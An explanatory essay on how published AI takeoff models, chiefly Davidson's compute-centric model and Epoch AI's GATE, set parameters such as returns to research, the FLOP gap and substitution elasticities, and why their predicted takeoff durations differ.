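# How published AI takeoff models set their parameters, and why their predictions differ

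## What a takeoff model calculates

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI systems go from doing some of the mental work people do to doing all of it, or from matching people to far surpassing them. A takeoff model is a set of equations that estimates the takeoff duration, which is the time between two stated levels of AI capability. The duration is separate from the start date, so a model can predict a takeoff that begins decades from now and lasts only a year.

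Modellers measure takeoff between different levels of AI capability. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, measured from human-level AI to superintelligence. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, started earlier, at AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks (weighted by their economic value in 2020), and ended at 100%. He called the 20% "fairly arbitrary". With a starting threshold of 5%, one success such as automated driving might be enough to reach it, and with a threshold of 50%, AI might already have transformed the economy by then.

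Every model compared here contains a feedback loop. An AI system that can do more tasks adds to economic output or research, the extra money and ideas go into building a better system, and that system can do still more tasks. In Davidson's model, the loop runs through software research, hardware research and companies' growing spending on training. When the loop is strong enough for progress to accelerate on its own, writers call it an intelligence explosion. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, describes the classic version as running through software alone, with AI designing better AI.

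Four families of published model put numbers on this loop:

- Tom Davidson's compute-centric model of 2023, known as the Full Takeoff Model, is according to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* an economic growth model that estimates the time from partial to total automation of the economy.
- Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, released *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, which simulates a world economy that invests in AI and tracks how much human work AI takes over.
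- The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, published forecasts in 2025 and 2026 of how soon AI would far surpass humans once it had automated AI research.
- Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, which Davidson wrote with Daniel Eth, and the companion piece *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, both from 2025, model progress in software alone.

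The model families share some developers. Davidson worked on two of them, and Epoch AI wrote the code for his 2023 model, as *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* records, before it built GATE. Agreement between the families is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independently developed models would be.

### Effective compute

Davidson's basic calculation divides how much better AI has to get by how fast it is getting better. The feedback loop complicates this because the speed changes along the way. If AI has to improve by three steps and progresses at half a step a year, the takeoff lasts six years. If AI's help doubles the speed after each step, the first step takes two years, the second takes one year and the third takes six months, so the takeoff lasts three and a half years.

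The distance is usually measured in effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. Engineers count computation in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on numbers with a decimal point. In Davidson's illustration, one FLOP spent on training with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. A training run of 10^25 FLOP in 2025 would then amount to 10^26 effective FLOP, measured in 2020 terms. If the developer also bought ten times as many chips, the two gains together would raise effective compute a hundredfold, or by two orders of magnitude (OOMs), each a factor of ten.

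Studies that *GATE* cites found that the computation needed to train a neural network to a fixed level of performance has halved every 9 to 16 months. At those rates, reaching the same level five years later would take roughly 1/13 to 1/100 of the computation.

To use this unit, Davidson's framework must make the strong assumption that some amount of computation, however large, would have been enough to train AGI with the ideas of 2020. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do nearly all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional.) The framework then treats every later discovery as reducing that amount. Anyone who thinks AGI requires an idea nobody has had yet will reject the unit, and therefore the framework's estimate of the distance to AGI. Epoch AI concedes a related weakness in *GATE*, which uses a single index to combine improvements that reduce the computation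 needed for existing abilities with new designs that make new abilities possible. The index also leaves out training data. Epoch AI defends the measure by arguing that few other factors predict AI progress at scale as well as computation adjusted for software.

### The law of motion for software

To get the speed, a modeller needs a rule that turns research into better software. Most takeoff models take theirs from the economist Charles Jones, who proposed it in 1995 for ideas in general. In the notation used here:

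growth rate of S = θ · S^(−φ) · I^λ

S is software efficiency, usually set to 1 at the start of the simulation. I is research input, which some modellers measure in money and others in researchers' effort. The constant θ sets the overall pace. The exponent λ measures how strongly research input raises the growth rate. At λ = 0.5, doubling research input makes efficiency grow only about 1.4 times as fast, because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ measures how strongly past progress lowers the growth rate. At φ = 0.5, software that is already twice as efficient improves only about 70% as fast, because researchers found the easy gains first, an effect economists call "fishing out". A negative φ would mean that each discovery makes the next one easier.

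The ratio λ/φ is called the returns to research, written r. (Epoch AI, in its writing on returns, and Forethought use β instead of φ.) Suppose research input keeps doubling at regular intervals and software growth has settled at a steady rate. The rate stays steady only if the fall in S^(−φ) exactly offsets the rise in I^λ, which requires S to double λ/φ times whenever I doubles. So r is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input.

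In ordinary research, the input comes from outside the equation: companies hire people. The takeoff case begins when AI does the research. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* sets out the simplest version, with research fully automated and a fixed stock of chips. Software that runs twice as efficiently lets the same chips do twice as much research, so I rises in proportion to S. Put S in the place of I and the two powers of S combine:

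growth rate of S ∝ S^(λ−φ)

If r is above 1 (equivalently, λ is greater than φ), each improvement makes the next one come sooner. If r is below 1, software keeps improving, but at a falling rate. If r is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant. Ajeya Cotra, whose research on AI timelines Davidson built on, called the first outcome "foom" and the second "fizzle".

Take λ = 0.6 and φ = 0.4, so that r = 1.5. The growth rate scales as S^0.2, and each doubling of software efficiency raises it by about 15%. Swap the two values and r falls to 0.67, the exponent becomes −0.2, and each doubling takes about 15% longer than the one before. If the first doubling takes a year in both cases, they part like this:

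| Doubling of software efficiency | Time it takes at r = 1.5 | Time it takes at r = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd | 10.4 months | 13.8 months |
| 3rd | 9.1 months | 15.8 months |
| 6th | 6 months | 24 months |
| 11th | 3 months | 48 months |

The first ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold gain, take 5.8 years in one case and 20 in the other. In the faster case, the doubling times shrink quickly enough that their sum is finite, so the model predicts infinitely efficient software after 7.7 years. Real software can't reach that, so modellers who allow r above 1 also need to set a ceiling on efficiency or some other point at which the calculation stops.

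The value of r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, and the difference between λ and φ determines how sharply. A model with λ = 0.6 and φ = 0.4 has the same r as one with λ = 0.3 and φ = 0.2, but each doubling raises the growth rate by about 15% in the first model and only about 7% in the second.

Epoch AI qualifies the threshold of 1. If the world keeps building chips, research input grows faster than software efficiency, and progress can accelerate even with r below 1. The derivation also leaves out the experiments researchers run. If better software does little to reduce the computing power these need, the simple rule overstates the case for an explosion. AI researchers can multiply only if software needs less computing power to *run*, whereas the distance to AGI depends on reducing the computing power needed to *train* it. GATE uses a single S for both kinds of efficiency,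 and the historical data often cover only one.

### When AI can do only some of the tasks

The step from S to I assumed that AI does all of the research. Before that point people still do part of it, and the model needs a formula for how much abundant, cheap AI labour contributes when human labour on the remaining tasks stays scarce. Economists have a standard one, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. It combines any number of inputs, and the substitution parameter ρ sets how easily one input can replace another. At ρ = 1 the inputs are interchangeable. At ρ = 0 the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, in which enough of one input can still make up for a shortage of another. Below 0 the scarce input limits the total. The elasticity of substitution equals 1/(1−ρ).

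*GATE* gives an example with ρ = −0.5, which corresponds to an elasticity of two thirds. Labour starts out spread evenly over all tasks. Then a third of the tasks get x times as much labour, and the rest stay as they were:

total = (⅓ · x^(−0.5) + ⅔ · 1^(−0.5))^(−2)

When x = 1, the bracket and the total both equal 1. When x = 100, the first term falls from 1/3 to 1/30, so the bracket is 0.7 and the total is 1/0.49, or about 2.04. As x goes to infinity, the first term vanishes and the total approaches (⅔)^(−2) = 2.25. Unlimited labour on a third of the tasks therefore multiplies the total by 2.25, and most of that gain occurs before x reaches 100.

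The 2.25 figure assumes that the people who used to do the automated third of the tasks stay idle. If they all moved to the remaining tasks, the figure would be about 3.4. It measures the gain in the combined labour input, although GATE's explanation calls it total output. GATE's full production formula combines labour with buildings and machines, and at the default weights output would at first rise only about 1.7 times.

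The result is very sensitive to ρ. With the same third of tasks automated, the limit is 1.5 at ρ = −1 and 7.6 at ρ = −0.2. The result is just as sensitive to the share of tasks automated. If ρ stays at −0.5 and the displaced workers stay idle, the maximum gain is fourfold when half of the tasks are automated, a hundredfold at 90%, and ten-thousandfold at 99%, and there is no limit at 100%.

Davidson applies this kind of formula to AI research as well as to the wider economy, and in AI research it limits the feedback loop. With a third of research tasks automated and ρ at −0.5, research input can rise to at most 2.25 times its original level, however efficient AI becomes. At λ = 0.6, that makes software progress at most 1.6 times as fast. Research input starts to rise in step with S only as AI automates the last tasks, and the condition on r applies only from that point.

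### Calibration without a precedent

Calibrating a model means setting the numerical values of its parameters. Economists can check a calibrated model of recessions against past recessions, but no AI takeoff has happened, so takeoff modellers can test only the parts of their models. They take the values for those parts from very different sources.

Modelers fit some values to data. The best-documented case is Stockfish, a free chess engine whose developers log their tests of proposed changes. Epoch AI used the number of tests as the research input, converted gains in playing strength into the extra computing time that would have produced the same gains, and estimated r from the two series. The estimate was slightly below 1, with a margin of error that included values above 1. Even an estimate from data this clean may not apply to language models.

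Another kind of fitting chooses a parameter so that the model starts at today's pace. In *GATE*, Epoch AI assumed that software efficiency now improves by 70% a year on $5 billion of research spending, inserted its chosen values of λ and φ, and solved the law of motion for θ. Since θ is chosen to make the simulation match today's pace, the match is no evidence that the simulation will be right about later years, which depend on λ and φ.

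Other values come from economics. Epoch AI based GATE's value for ρ on published elasticities. There is plenty of evidence on these, but it concerns whole economies, and Epoch AI applied it to tasks divided between people and AI.

Some parameters have no measurements to draw on, so modellers rely on people's judgment. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* based its limit on software efficiency on interviews, according to an online comment by one of its authors. The interviewees discussed ways to improve on the efficiency of the human brain and guessed how large the gains would be, and other people then reviewed the results. Epoch AI needed a similar limit for *GATE*, called the parameter "highly speculative", and chose a round number after some rough arguments. Davidson said he could only make guesses "weakly informed by evidence from ML [machine learning] and biology"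 about the distance his model has to cover.

Epoch AI writes in *GATE* that there is "still very limited empirical evidence" to anchor many of the key parameters, including the returns to research, the pace of automation and the substitutability of tasks. One partial remedy it suggests is to extend the model to predict wages and interest rates. Because these prices reflect expectations about the future, they could be used to check the model before any takeoff was complete.

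Modellers commonly handle uncertainty about parameters with a Monte Carlo analysis. They give each parameter a range instead of a single value, have a computer draw thousands of combinations, run the model on each, and report the spread of durations. For Davidson's model, Epoch AI drew 10,000 combinations. The spread reflects only the uncertainty that the modeller put in. The Forethought author who had interviewed people about the software limit conceded that it was "totally fair" to say the paper's own range should have been much wider, with more weight on dramatic outcomes.

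## Davidson's compute-centric model

Davidson built the Full Takeoff Model at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, as an extension of Ajeya Cotra's forecast, known as Bio Anchors. Bio Anchors estimated how much computation it would take to train AGI and when developers could afford it, but left out the help that weaker AI systems might give along the way. Davidson added an earlier threshold, for AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks, and let AI speed up research and economic growth between that threshold and AGI.

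Davidson measures takeoff from when AI could "readily automate" 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate 100%. "Readily" means that automation would be profitable, and that organisations could rearrange their work for it within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough computing power to replace everyone who does the tasks. If people write a billion emails a day, AI can readily automate email only once it can write more than a billion equally useful ones a day. The definition concerns what AI could do, so regulation or caution could keep it out of most workplaces long after takeoff had ended. Davidson estimated that AI at the 20% mark could add about $10 trillion a year to a world economy of about $100 trillion.

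### One time step

At the start of each step in the simulation, developers spend a share of world output on AI chips and use some of those chips for the largest training run. The effective compute of that run is the dollars spent on it multiplied by the number of FLOP a dollar buys and by the efficiency of the software.

The size of the training run determines which tasks AI can do. In Davidson's best-guess scenario, a run of 10^32 effective FLOP, measured in 2020 terms, produces AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks, and a run of 10^36 produces AI that can do all of them. In between, the share rises with the size of the run. The model then checks whether the world has enough chips to run the AI at the necessary scale, which it usually does. In the best-guess scenario, there is enough computing power for roughly 10 trillion AGIs by the time developers train the first one.

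The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* places three CES production functions at the model's core, one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research. AI does the tasks it can automate, and people do the other cognitive tasks. Capital, meaning machines and equipment, does a fixed share of tasks that neither people nor AI can do. In software research, experiment compute takes the place of capital.

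The outputs of these functions determine the inputs available in the next step. Goods and services add up to world GDP, part of which pays for more capital and chips. Hardware research raises the number of FLOP a dollar buys, but with a delay, since manufacturers sometimes have to upgrade or build factories. Software research lets AI reach the same performance with fewer FLOP. The next training run is therefore larger, AI can do more tasks, and the cycle repeats. Only the labour force and general productivity follow paths that the modeller sets in advance.

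How much AI contributes before it can do everything depends on the substitution parameter ρ. Davidson assumes that people whose tasks AI takes over move immediately to the tasks that remain. If AI has automated a share x of the tasks, output rises by a factor of at least 1/(1−x), because the same people now concentrate on fewer tasks. If AI labour is unlimited, the factor reaches

1/(1−x)^(1−1/ρ)

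Davidson's best guess is ρ = −0.5, which makes the exponent 3. Automating 20% of tasks then multiplies output by between 1.25 and 2, automating 50% by between 2 and 8, and automating 75% by between 4 and 64. In research, the gain from AI multiplies the gain from extra spending, so if companies double their research input and AI doubles it again, total research input is four times as large.

Capital sets a further limit. Davidson's "wild guess" was that, with unlimited AGIs but no additional machines, GDP would rise about sixfold and hardware research about a hundredfold. He set the limit on GDP much lower because he thought billions of very fast copies of the smartest people could accelerate research enormously, but could not speed up the supply of goods and services nearly as much with existing technology.

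### The settings and the reasons for them

Davidson expected investment to grow faster once investors and governments "wake up" to what AI could earn, which happens in the model when AI can automate 6% of tasks. He pointed out that AI short of AGI might add tens of trillions of dollars a year to the economy, while spending on AI research and chips was then in the tens of billions. The growth rates below are continuous, so 22% a year means doubling about every three years.

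| Setting | Best guess | Davidson's reason |
|---|---|---|
| AGI training requirement | 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms | Cotra's median of 10^35 for economically transformative AI, plus one OOM because AGI is probably harder |
| FLOP gap | 4 OOMs; plausible range 1 to 8 | Comparisons with AI benchmarks, brains and workplaces |
| Returns to hardware research | 5 | Fit to past research spending and the computing power a dollar bought |
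| Returns to software research | 1.25 | Fit to a cautious estimate of past progress and a "shaky" estimate of spending |
| ρ between cognitive tasks | −0.5 | Evidence he called "weakly-relevant" |
| Limit from fixed capital | 6 times GDP; 100 times hardware research | Judgement about what unlimited AI labour could achieve |
| Growth of hardware research input after wake-up | 17% a year, up from 4% | Past growth in hardware and other research, including US defence and space research after the Second World War |
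| Growth of software research input after wake-up | 25% a year, up from 20% | Small current spending beside AI's potential value |
| Growth of world spending on AI chips after wake-up | 22% a year | Chip-industry revenue, the time it takes to build a factory, and wartime munitions production |
| Growth in the largest run's share of chips after wake-up | 72% a year until it reaches a cap | Room to raise the share by 1 to 2 OOMs in 2030 |

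Davidson describes the last of these as roughly a tripling each year, but a continuous growth rate of 72% is about a doubling. His estimate that training runs would at first grow by 0.7 OOMs a year fits the lower figure.

Davidson deliberately chose a cautious software setting. Most measurements in particular fields showed algorithmic efficiency doubling every one to two years, but he followed Cotra in assuming that the efficiency relevant to AGI doubled every two and a half years. Had he assumed a doubling every 15 months on the same spending, his estimate of the returns would have been 2.5 instead of 1.25. He estimated that a more aggressive assumption would bring AGI forward by two to five years and also shorten takeoff. Even returns of 1.25 exceed the threshold of 1, so acceleration would sustain itself unless experiment compute ran short.

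The model's returns to hardware are 5, far higher than its returns to software, but hardware progress speeds up slowly because these returns apply to cumulative spending. If annual spending growth jumps from 5% to 17%, cumulative spending growth takes about eight years to reach 10%. The number of FLOP a dollar buys therefore doubles only about every three years at first.

### How Davidson estimated the FLOP gap

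The FLOP gap is how far training runs have to scale during takeoff. Davidson's full text, *Takeoff speeds report*, gives eight considerations for estimating it and weights each from 1 to 5. The one with the largest weight is an upper limit. The biggest training run at the time had used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so if AGI needs 10^36, the gap can't exceed 12 orders of magnitude. AI was also nowhere near able to do 20% of cognitive work, so Davidson wanted to place that milestone above 10^27 FLOP, which lowers the limit to 9 orders of magnitude.

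Differences between tasks suggest a wide gap. Lukas Finnveden extrapolated the scores of OpenAI's GPT language models on several benchmarks, and in one version the easiest benchmark passed 90% about 4 OOMs before the hardest. Davidson lowered this to 3 because later models made better use of additional computation, then added 2 because paid work is more varied than language tests. Training time also suggests a wide gap. If AI can learn the easy tasks from ten-second examples but needs month-long ones for the hardest, that difference alone accounts for about 5 OOMs.

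Data on human brains suggest a narrow gap. From studies of brain volume and IQ, Davidson estimated that a 10% larger brain goes with about 4.5 more IQ points. A tenfold increase is about 24 successive increases of 10%, so it would go with about 110 more points, roughly the difference between an IQ of 45 and one of 155. A model ten times larger needs about a hundred times as much training computation, so the gap would be 2 OOMs. Other assumptions reduced it to half an OOM. The extrapolation goes far beyond the range of the data. It also treats ability as a single scale, even though a pocket calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which a person with an IQ of 45 can't do mentally.

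The difficulty of automating only part of a job is another argument for a narrow gap. An AI that can write a presentation from a neatly formatted plan saves little time if someone first has to produce the plan in that format. Companies might therefore automate few parts of a job until AI can do nearly all of it. Davidson gave this argument a weight of 4, the same as the argument from differences between tasks, and settled on 4 OOMs overall. He would expect a gap of 2 to 3 OOMs if AGI needed only 10^30 FLOP to train, and 5 to 6 if it needed 10^38 or more.

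### Results

Davidson estimated the length of takeoff in stages. A rough calculation with rising investment but no help from AI gave eight years. The full model, which includes more bottlenecks, raised this to 12 years. Letting AI do research and other work then cut it to five years, his best guess.

The Monte Carlo analysis produced shorter takeoffs. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* reports a median takeoff duration of 3.6 years and a median AGI date of 2045. Davidson's summary of June 2023 gives slightly different medians, 2.9 years and 2043, along with the full distribution:

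| Percentile | Years from 20% to 100%, general economy | Years from 20% to 100%, software and hardware research | Year AI could automate all cognitive tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2025 |
| 10th | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2029 |
| 20th | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2032 |
| 50th | 2.9 | 4.3 | 2043 |
| 80th | 7.6 | 9.6 | 2070 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 14.6 | 2100 or later |
| 99th | 28 | 30.7 | 2100 or later |

The durations cover only simulations that reach full automation by 2100. Each column is ranked separately, so a simulation with a very short takeoff does not necessarily have an early AGI date.

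The median of many simulations can differ from a single run at the best guesses, because the Monte Carlo changes which combinations of settings occur. For each parameter, half the values were drawn from between Davidson's conservative figure and his best guess, and half from between his best guess and his aggressive figure. A combination was redrawn if it implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. A low training requirement combined with a wide FLOP gap implies this, because it puts the 20% milestone within reach of existing training runs. Discarding such cases reduced the median FLOP gap from 4 OOMs to 3.3 and the median takeoff from about five years to four. The simulations also allowed for AI research being easier to automate than the rest of the economy. In those cases AI is already speeding up research considerably when takeoff begins, which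 reduced the median takeoff to about three years.

The results depend heavily on the distribution of training requirements. When Davidson reran the analysis with a median of about 10^31 FLOP instead of 10^36, the median takeoff time fell to 1.7 years and the median AGI date to 2033. Lower training requirements leave less room for a wide gap. They also mean that takeoff starts while the largest training run still uses a small share of the world's chips, so developers can cross much of the gap just by using more chips.

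If the requirement for AGI stays fixed, a wider gap lengthens takeoff but makes AGI arrive sooner, because AI that is useful for research arrives earlier.

Davidson's own median was three years, the same as the computer's, but he put a 10% chance on a takeoff shorter than about four months and another 10% on one longer than 20 years. He included the short takeoffs because ability might jump suddenly, which the model excludes, and the long ones because of possible delays in deploying AI, moving workers and gathering training data. He expected AGI to lead to superintelligence in less than a year, since AGI would increase the work going into software research more than tenfold.

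### The case for the model and the objections

The best argument for Davidson's approach holds even if many of the model's numbers are wrong. Davidson argues that three beliefs are hard to hold together: that AI short of AGI will generate tens of trillions of dollars a year, that AGI doesn't require an extreme amount of computation, and that decades will separate the two. Profits on that scale would attract investment, and AI would speed up its own development, so training runs would grow quickly. Unless AGI's computation requirement is extreme, training runs would reach it within about ten years. Someone who expects a takeoff lasting decades therefore has to believe that AGI is very hard to train, or explain why the money or the speed-up would not appear.

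AI took decades to go from amateur to champion level in chess, Go and draughts, and Davidson counts this among the strongest arguments for a slow takeoff. He suggests that the comparison may not hold, because investment in those projects grew more slowly, they had no AI systems helping with the research, and the skill gap between paid players and champions is much narrower than the gap between amateurs and champions. The last point helps him most, because his model concerns paid work.

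In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, one reviewer called the draft close to the best that this kind of analysis could achieve but objected to its estimate of the FLOP gap. The reviewer argued that the gap should reflect the distance between the easiest and hardest paid tasks for AI, and that evidence from a single game or from IQ can set only a lower bound on that distance. The estimate should therefore rely on the highest lower bound rather than an average of them. On that reasoning, the comparisons between tasks, at about 5 orders of magnitude, should outweigh the brain comparisons.

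Davidson kept his estimate of the gap at 4. The *Takeoff speeds report* concedes that comparisons with brains underestimate the gap because they ignore AI's uneven strengths. His main remaining reason for going below 5 is that partly automating a job is difficult, but he does not quantify this effect. The reviewer's case for a somewhat wider gap, and hence a longer takeoff, looks strong.

The same reviewer wanted the model to let developers substitute thinking time for some training, an option that was switched off in the draft. An AI that generates many answers and picks the best can match one with a much larger training run. Davidson cites an OpenAI result in which choosing among 100 solutions to a maths problem helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. In the published summary, he estimates that this substitution could shrink the training run needed for full automation by 1 to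 3 OOMs and bring AGI about five years closer in the best-guess scenario. He also lists it as one reason his median date is ten years earlier than Cotra's.

A more technical objection is that Davidson's formula multiplies software by hardware, so a software improvement is worth the same factor at every size of training run. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* points to a comparison between two language model designs, the LSTM and the transformer that replaced it, in which the transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run. If that trend is extrapolated from runs of 10^24 FLOP to 10^36, the change of design would be worth about 150 times more than the formula allows. If future discoveries behave similarly, the model underestimates software progress. However, a single pair of designs is weak evidence for an extrapolation across 12 orders of magnitude.

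The model also includes no delay before new AI starts work. The reviewer noted that progress can accelerate without limit only if the delay between inventing something and using it shrinks towards zero. Davidson accepts that leaving out these delays is a limitation, and he lengthened his personal estimate of takeoff by about 30% to account for these and other frictions. But he doesn't expect long delays in AI research or chip production, where companies face fewer regulations and no wary customers. In a separate review presented to Davidson, Kannegieter offered five arguments for later dates.

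Others doubted that economists' growth models had enough evidence behind them to forecast AI at all. Davidson replied that he knew of no better way to predict what research spending would achieve, and that he had given the returns wide ranges for this reason. The reviewer suggested testing the model by starting it in 2012 and comparing its predictions with the next ten years of AI progress, but acknowledged that Davidson had probably chosen some settings with those years in mind.

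### Updates since 2023

Davidson later used a different model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, where the returns to software research worsen as efficiency approaches its ceiling, so an explosion eventually slows.

Another author has updated the 2023 model. According to *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, effective compute had been growing about 12-fold a year, while the original settings implied about 2.5-fold. Without help from AI, crossing 4 OOMs would take ten years at the original rate and less than four at the faster one. But part of the faster growth came from larger training runs, and developers can't keep increasing their size at that rate indefinitely.

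The update also assumes that AI could already automate between 1% and 10% of AI research tasks. To be consistent with that assumption, it lowers the AGI training requirement from 10^36 to about 10^32 effective FLOP. With both changes, the model predicts full automation of the economy around 2030. The lower requirement is based on a rough judgement about what AI can do today, but the growth figures come from data, which show that Davidson's 2023 settings assumed too slow a pace of training.

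## Epoch's GATE model

Davidson had to guess how fast AI investment would grow once investors noticed how much AI could earn. Epoch AI's *GATE* calculates that investment by assuming a planner who runs the world economy, knows how AI will develop, and decides each year how much output to spend on AI and how much to leave for people to consume. Much of the rest of the model follows Davidson's, including the FLOP gap and the assumption that larger training runs let AI do more tasks.

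GATE has three modules. The AI development module turns spending into effective compute, the automation module turns effective compute into AI labour, and the macroeconomic module turns labour and capital into output. The planner then spends part of that output on AI.

### From dollars to effective compute

The planner can spend on chips, hardware research or software research. Better software makes every existing chip more useful, but better hardware improves only the chips bought from then on, so its gains take years to spread as new chips replace old ones. About 30% of chips wear out each year, a rate Epoch AI took from failures in the Titan supercomputer.

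Chips cost more when the world tries to build them quickly, and Epoch AI represents this with an adjustment cost. Suppose that in one year the planner adds new computing capacity equal to a fraction g of the existing stock. At the default settings, the bill is

cost = ((1 + 2g)^4 − 1) / 8

where 1 is the price of replacing the whole existing stock at normal prices. Adding 10% costs about a third more than normal, adding 50% costs almost four times as much, and doubling the stock costs ten times as much. A budget that would double the stock at normal prices enlarges it by only 37%, before wear. The penalty for ordinary machines and buildings is much milder: doubling those in a year costs 1.5 times the normal price.

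The 2 in the formula is the adjustment timescale in years. Epoch AI based it on a study of 635 chip factories, which took between 1.6 and 2.2 years from construction to production, depending on the region. Epoch AI chose the exponent of 4 by judgement. Economists commonly use a quadratic formula for ordinary capital, and Epoch AI assumed that costs would climb more steeply for AI chips because the chips need specialised equipment and materials.

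### From effective compute to AI labour

AI can do 10% of tasks when the simulation starts, and this share stays constant until the largest training run crosses a threshold. Beyond the threshold, each tenfold increase in the run's effective FLOP raises the share by about 15 percentage points, until AI can do all tasks at 10^36.5 effective FLOP. The FLOP gap fraction sets the threshold. At its default of 0.55, the share rises over the last 55% (about 6 orders of magnitude) of the distance between the largest run of early 2025 and the run needed for full automation.

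Like Davidson's model, GATE lets developers substitute thinking time for some training. A hundredfold increase in running compute makes up for a tenfold smaller training run, and running compute can increase by at most 100,000-fold. A training run of 10^34 effective FLOP is therefore enough to automate even the hardest task, but only with 100,000 times the minimum running compute.

The planner uses the computing power left over from training to run "digital workers", Epoch AI's unit for the AI labour that replaces one person on one task. A digital worker needs 10^15 effective FLOP a year on the easiest task and 10^24 on the hardest. Epoch AI based the lower figure on software that reads printed characters and the higher on an estimate of the human brain's computation. The computing power available at the start could run ten trillion digital workers on the easiest task, but only 10,000 on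 the hardest.

The macroeconomic module combines human and digital workers across all tasks with a CES function, then combines that total with capital:

output = A · (combined labour)^0.65 · (capital)^0.35

By default, workers displaced by automation move immediately to the remaining tasks, as in Davidson's model. Users can choose the opposite extreme, in which displaced workers never work again. Epoch AI says this choice usually makes little difference to growth.

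GATE holds general productivity, A, constant. AI can do more of the existing work, but it cannot raise productivity by inventing new materials or better ways to organise a factory. Epoch AI concedes that this may make its growth figures too low. Epoch AI left this effect out because, at many settings, growth would accelerate until consumption became infinite, and the planner's problem would be hard to solve.

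### The planner's choice

Each year the planner divides output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips, hardware research and software research, and divides computing power between training and running AI. The aim is to make this total as large as possible:

∫ e^(−(β − n)t) · (c^(1−η) − 1)/(1−η) dt

Here c is consumption per person and n is population growth. The discount rate β, 5% a year by default, makes later consumption count for less. The parameter η controls how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. At the default of 1.45, someone whose consumption doubles values an extra dollar about 63% less. A planner who expects people to be far richer after automation therefore has some reason to let them consume more now, but also a reason to spend on AI now, because that makes people richer sooner.

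Because no formula gives the best plan directly, the computer searches for it. It starts with a guess for each year's decisions over 160 years, adjusts those decisions step by step in whatever direction raises the total, and reports the first 80 years. The search can go wrong, so Epoch AI advises users who get a strange result to change the settings slightly and see whether the result changes a lot.

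The planner normally knows from the start that AI will be able to do every task. An optional setting makes the planner uncertain about this, which leads it to invest more cautiously. For example, the planner might give a 50% chance that automation will stop at half of all tasks, a 30% chance that it will stop at 80%, and a 20% chance that it will reach 100%. Once AI can do more than half of all tasks, the planner rules out the first possibility and raises the probabilities of the other two to 60% and 40%.

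### Research measured in dollars

GATE uses the same law of motion as most takeoff models, but defines research input I as spending in dollars. It has no separate term for AI researchers or experiment compute. AI therefore speeds up research only by making the economy richer and giving the planner a reason to spend more.

Additional research spending has a weak effect on software progress. Epoch AI started from λ = 0.4 for human research labour, which it estimated from Stockfish, and multiplied it by 0.35 to get 0.14, because some of the extra money raises prices instead of buying more research. Doubling the research budget makes software improve only about 10% faster, and a thousandfold increase makes it improve 2.6 times as fast. The planner can afford the thousandfold increase without help from AI, since software research starts at $5 billion a year in a world economy of $110 trillion.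 If AI then made the economy ten times larger and research kept its share, software progress would speed up by another factor of 1.4. These figures leave out the slowdown as researchers use up the easy gains.

Epoch AI chose to measure research in dollars because that was simpler than tracking human and AI researchers separately. It argues that anyone who expects human researchers to remain a bottleneck can lower λ, and that spending will become a better measure of research as people do less of the work.

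The second argument does not account for automation changing how much research a dollar buys, and λ stays the same throughout a GATE simulation. If AI could do research work at a hundredth of the present cost, the same budget would buy a hundred times as much work. At λ = 0.4 for labour, software would then improve about six times as fast, provided that researchers had enough computing power for their experiments. In GATE, software would not improve any faster until the planner spent more money.

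### The default settings

| Setting | Default | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| ρ between labour tasks | −0.65 | Published elasticities of 0.45 to 0.87 |
| λ for hardware and for software | 0.14 | 0.4 for research labour, times 0.35 for price effects |
| φ for hardware | 0.0769 | 0.4 divided by Davidson's estimated returns of 5.2 |
| φ for software | 0.32 | 0.4 divided by estimated returns of 1.25 |
| AGI training requirement | 10^36.5 effective FLOP | Cotra's estimates from 2020 |
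| FLOP gap fraction | 0.55 | A guess that automation starts to spread after another decade of scaling |
| Tasks automated at the start | 10% | Fitted to the share of world output spent on computing |
| Largest training run at the start | 5 × 10^25 FLOP | Google's Gemini Ultra |
| Software ceiling | 10^4 times the efficiency of 2025 | Rough arguments |
| Compute adjustment cost exponent | 4 | Judgement about the chip supply chain |
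| Compute adjustment timescale | 2 years | Time to build a chip factory |
| Hardware research spending at the start | $100 billion a year | Research budgets of large chip companies |
| Software research spending at the start | $5 billion a year | 50,000 researchers at $100,000 each |

Epoch AI took the elasticities behind ρ, 0.45 and 0.87, from a 2019 review by Knoblach, Rössler and Zwerschke. These convert to ρ values of −1.22 and −0.15, which average −0.69. Epoch AI wrote down the same calculation but gave the answer as −0.65.

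This slip matters little compared with the width of the published range. If AI supplied unlimited labour for half of all tasks and people moved to the other half, combined labour would rise by a factor of about 5.8 at ρ = −0.65 and 5.5 at −0.69. The factor would be 3.5 at the low end of the range and about 200 at the high end. GATE allows values only up to −0.2, which excludes the high end. The review also concerned substitution between capital and labour, not between kinds of work. The default is a reasonable placeholder, but the evidence does not determine its exact value.

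Cotra estimated the training requirement in 2020, for the algorithms of that year, but GATE counts effective FLOP relative to 2025 software. Epoch AI does not describe any adjustment for the progress in between. At the rates it cites, five years of algorithmic progress would have lowered the requirement by one to two OOMs. GATE's requirement of 10^36.5 is therefore stricter than Davidson's 10^36 by considerably more than half an OOM.

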